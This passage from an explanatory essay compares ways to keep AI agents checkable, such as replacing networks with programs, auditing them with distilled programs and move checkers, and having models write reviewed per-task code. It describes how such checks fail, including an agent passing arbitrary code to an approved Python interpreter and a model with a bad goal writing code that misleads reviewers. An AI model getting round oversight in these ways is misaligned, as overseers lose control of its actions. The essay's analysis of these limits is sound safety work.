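different memory contents, where L is the number of entries in the agent's memory and B is the largest value of an entry. For ten entries with values from 0 to 9, that is about ten billion. Reading the agent's code or weights doesn't make the worst case easy either. These results concern arbitrary agents, and they don't rule out a proof for a particular program like the braking rule. They are a much bigger obstacle for the office assistant, which can write and run any code it likes.

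### Who pays for replacement

Tegmark and Omohundro accept that their plan could be very expensive. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, in a world economy of about $105 trillion. A company that bore such costs alone would fail Hubinger's test of training competitiveness, because less careful rivals would overtake it. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore bind the rivals too, through global hardware standards. Rudin proposes a milder rule: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody could deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Her rule would never reduce accuracy, but it would give no protection where only a neural network can perform the task.

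Replacing the neural agent with a program could pass both of Hubinger's tests in the warehouse if robots that wait for people still deliver on time. For the office assistant, replacement fails the performance test because nobody has a program that does the same work.

Alignment researchers seem to have said little in 2025 and 2026 about building general agents as programs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes five ways to build more readable models, and all five modify the network instead of replacing it. These methods have an alignment tax of their own. One sets most of the weights to zero during training, sometimes more than 99 percent of them, which leaves small groups of connections that people can trace but usually makes the model less capable. Larger models recover some of the loss, but training them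 takes much more computation, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

### Letting the network act and auditing it

Developers who want the network's full performance can leave it in control and distill a program from it for people to study. In the warehouse, such a program might include this rule:

```
if battery < 20 percent: go to the charger
else:                    take the nearest order
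```

An engineer who reads the program may wonder what happens when a robot has 21 percent charge left and the nearest order is at the far end of the building. She can then test the network in that situation.

Rudin objects that any such summary must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the network everywhere, nobody would need the network. A summary may also reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

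Looking inside the network doesn't fully solve this. Researchers try to identify the connected parts responsible for a behavior, called a circuit, but Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80 percent of the variation in that behavior. The parts left out may handle unusual cases. Researchers also study simpler replacements for networks, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that these are fragile enough for someone to make an interpretation misleading. The paper's analysis can also help certify when an interpretation is reliable.

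Summarizing the office assistant as a program would pose a more basic problem. The warehouse program can refer to battery levels and distances, but the assistant's input is text. A program summarizing the assistant would need conditions such as "if the email sounds urgent", which another network would have to evaluate.

Programs can also check a network's actions as it works. The move checkers that Lou and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash raised its average reward on the 16 one-player games from 0.673 to 0.745. The complete programs did better still, but finding them took about six times as many search iterations.

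A game has a clear definition of an illegal move, which most office work lacks. Even when people agree on what to forbid, a checker can miss it. Franco and Gershenson show that no finite list of banned programs is enough, because infinitely many other programs behave the same way as the banned ones. A list of approved tools also fails if it includes a Python interpreter, because the agent can pass any program to it as data. Removing the interpreter would close this gap but make the agent much less useful.

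By Hubinger's tests, auditing is the easiest of the three approaches to adopt, because the network keeps its performance. But it gives the weakest assurance, because the network can still do things that neither the summary nor the checker covers.

### Writing one program for each task

A capable model can instead write a fixed program for each bounded task, as in the AutoHarness and StarCraft experiments. In the warehouse, the model would read the simulator's code, write a program that routes the robots, and test it. Engineers would review the program before installing it, and the model would not be used again until the layout changed.

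This gives up less performance than one might expect, because the model can use everything it knows while writing the program. The office assistant could do some of its work this way, for instance by writing a program that copies hours from timesheets into the payroll system every Friday and flags any total above 60. Translating old software into another programming language, an example Dalrymple and colleagues use, is also a good candidate. Much of the specification already exists, since the new program has to behave like the old one.

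The main objection is that people now have to trust the model that writes the code. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the coding agent did everything from reading the simulator to revising the program without human intervention. A mistake or a bad goal in the model could end up in the program, and code can mislead its reviewers. People also have to choose the right objective. If they ask only for fast deliveries, the program may park robots in front of a fire exit, and a reviewer who checks only delivery times will approve it.

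Supporters reply that people can examine a fixed program before it acts, for example by running it on thousands of test days. The tests are more convincing if the model never receives the results, as in Zhang and colleagues' final evaluations. A network with frozen weights allows the same tests, so testing alone doesn't favor programs. But people can also read and edit programs and, when the programs are simple enough, prove things about them.

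Proofs could also reduce the need to trust the model. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and its proof, but not the program that checks the proof. They point out that a checker for one widely used system of formal mathematics takes only 300 lines of Python. If the checker accepts the proof, the code meets its specification whether or not the model was honest. AI has become much better at finding proofs since they wrote this in 2023, so writing the specification, which they leave to people, is now probably the harder part.

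Reviewing a program adds to its cost. In the earlier example from the text games, a program that cost $50 to find paid for itself after 19 runs. If review costs another $100, it needs 57 runs. A warehouse would reach 57 runs quickly, but a weekly payroll job would take more than a year, and the problem with the Berlin supplier may come up only once.

Lou and colleagues hope to build a library of reusable code, which would spread these costs over many tasks. They also want to train the resulting skills back into the language model. That might improve the model, but the skills would then be inside a network again, where nobody could read them.

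A growing collection of programs also needs to be reviewed as a whole. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one office program might save customer records to a shared folder, while another publishes that folder every night. Each could pass its own review. A company with 100 such programs has 4,950 pairs to consider, plus larger combinations.

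This approach can pass both of Hubinger's tests on repetitive, well-defined work, but it works less well for an assistant that receives a stream of different requests. If the assistant writes a program for each of 200 requests a day and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each program, the reviews take about 33 hours a day. If it runs the programs without review, it is an ordinary coding agent, and Franco and Gershenson's results apply to it. A company could review only the programs that handle money or private data, but at this volume the model would probably have to sort the requests.
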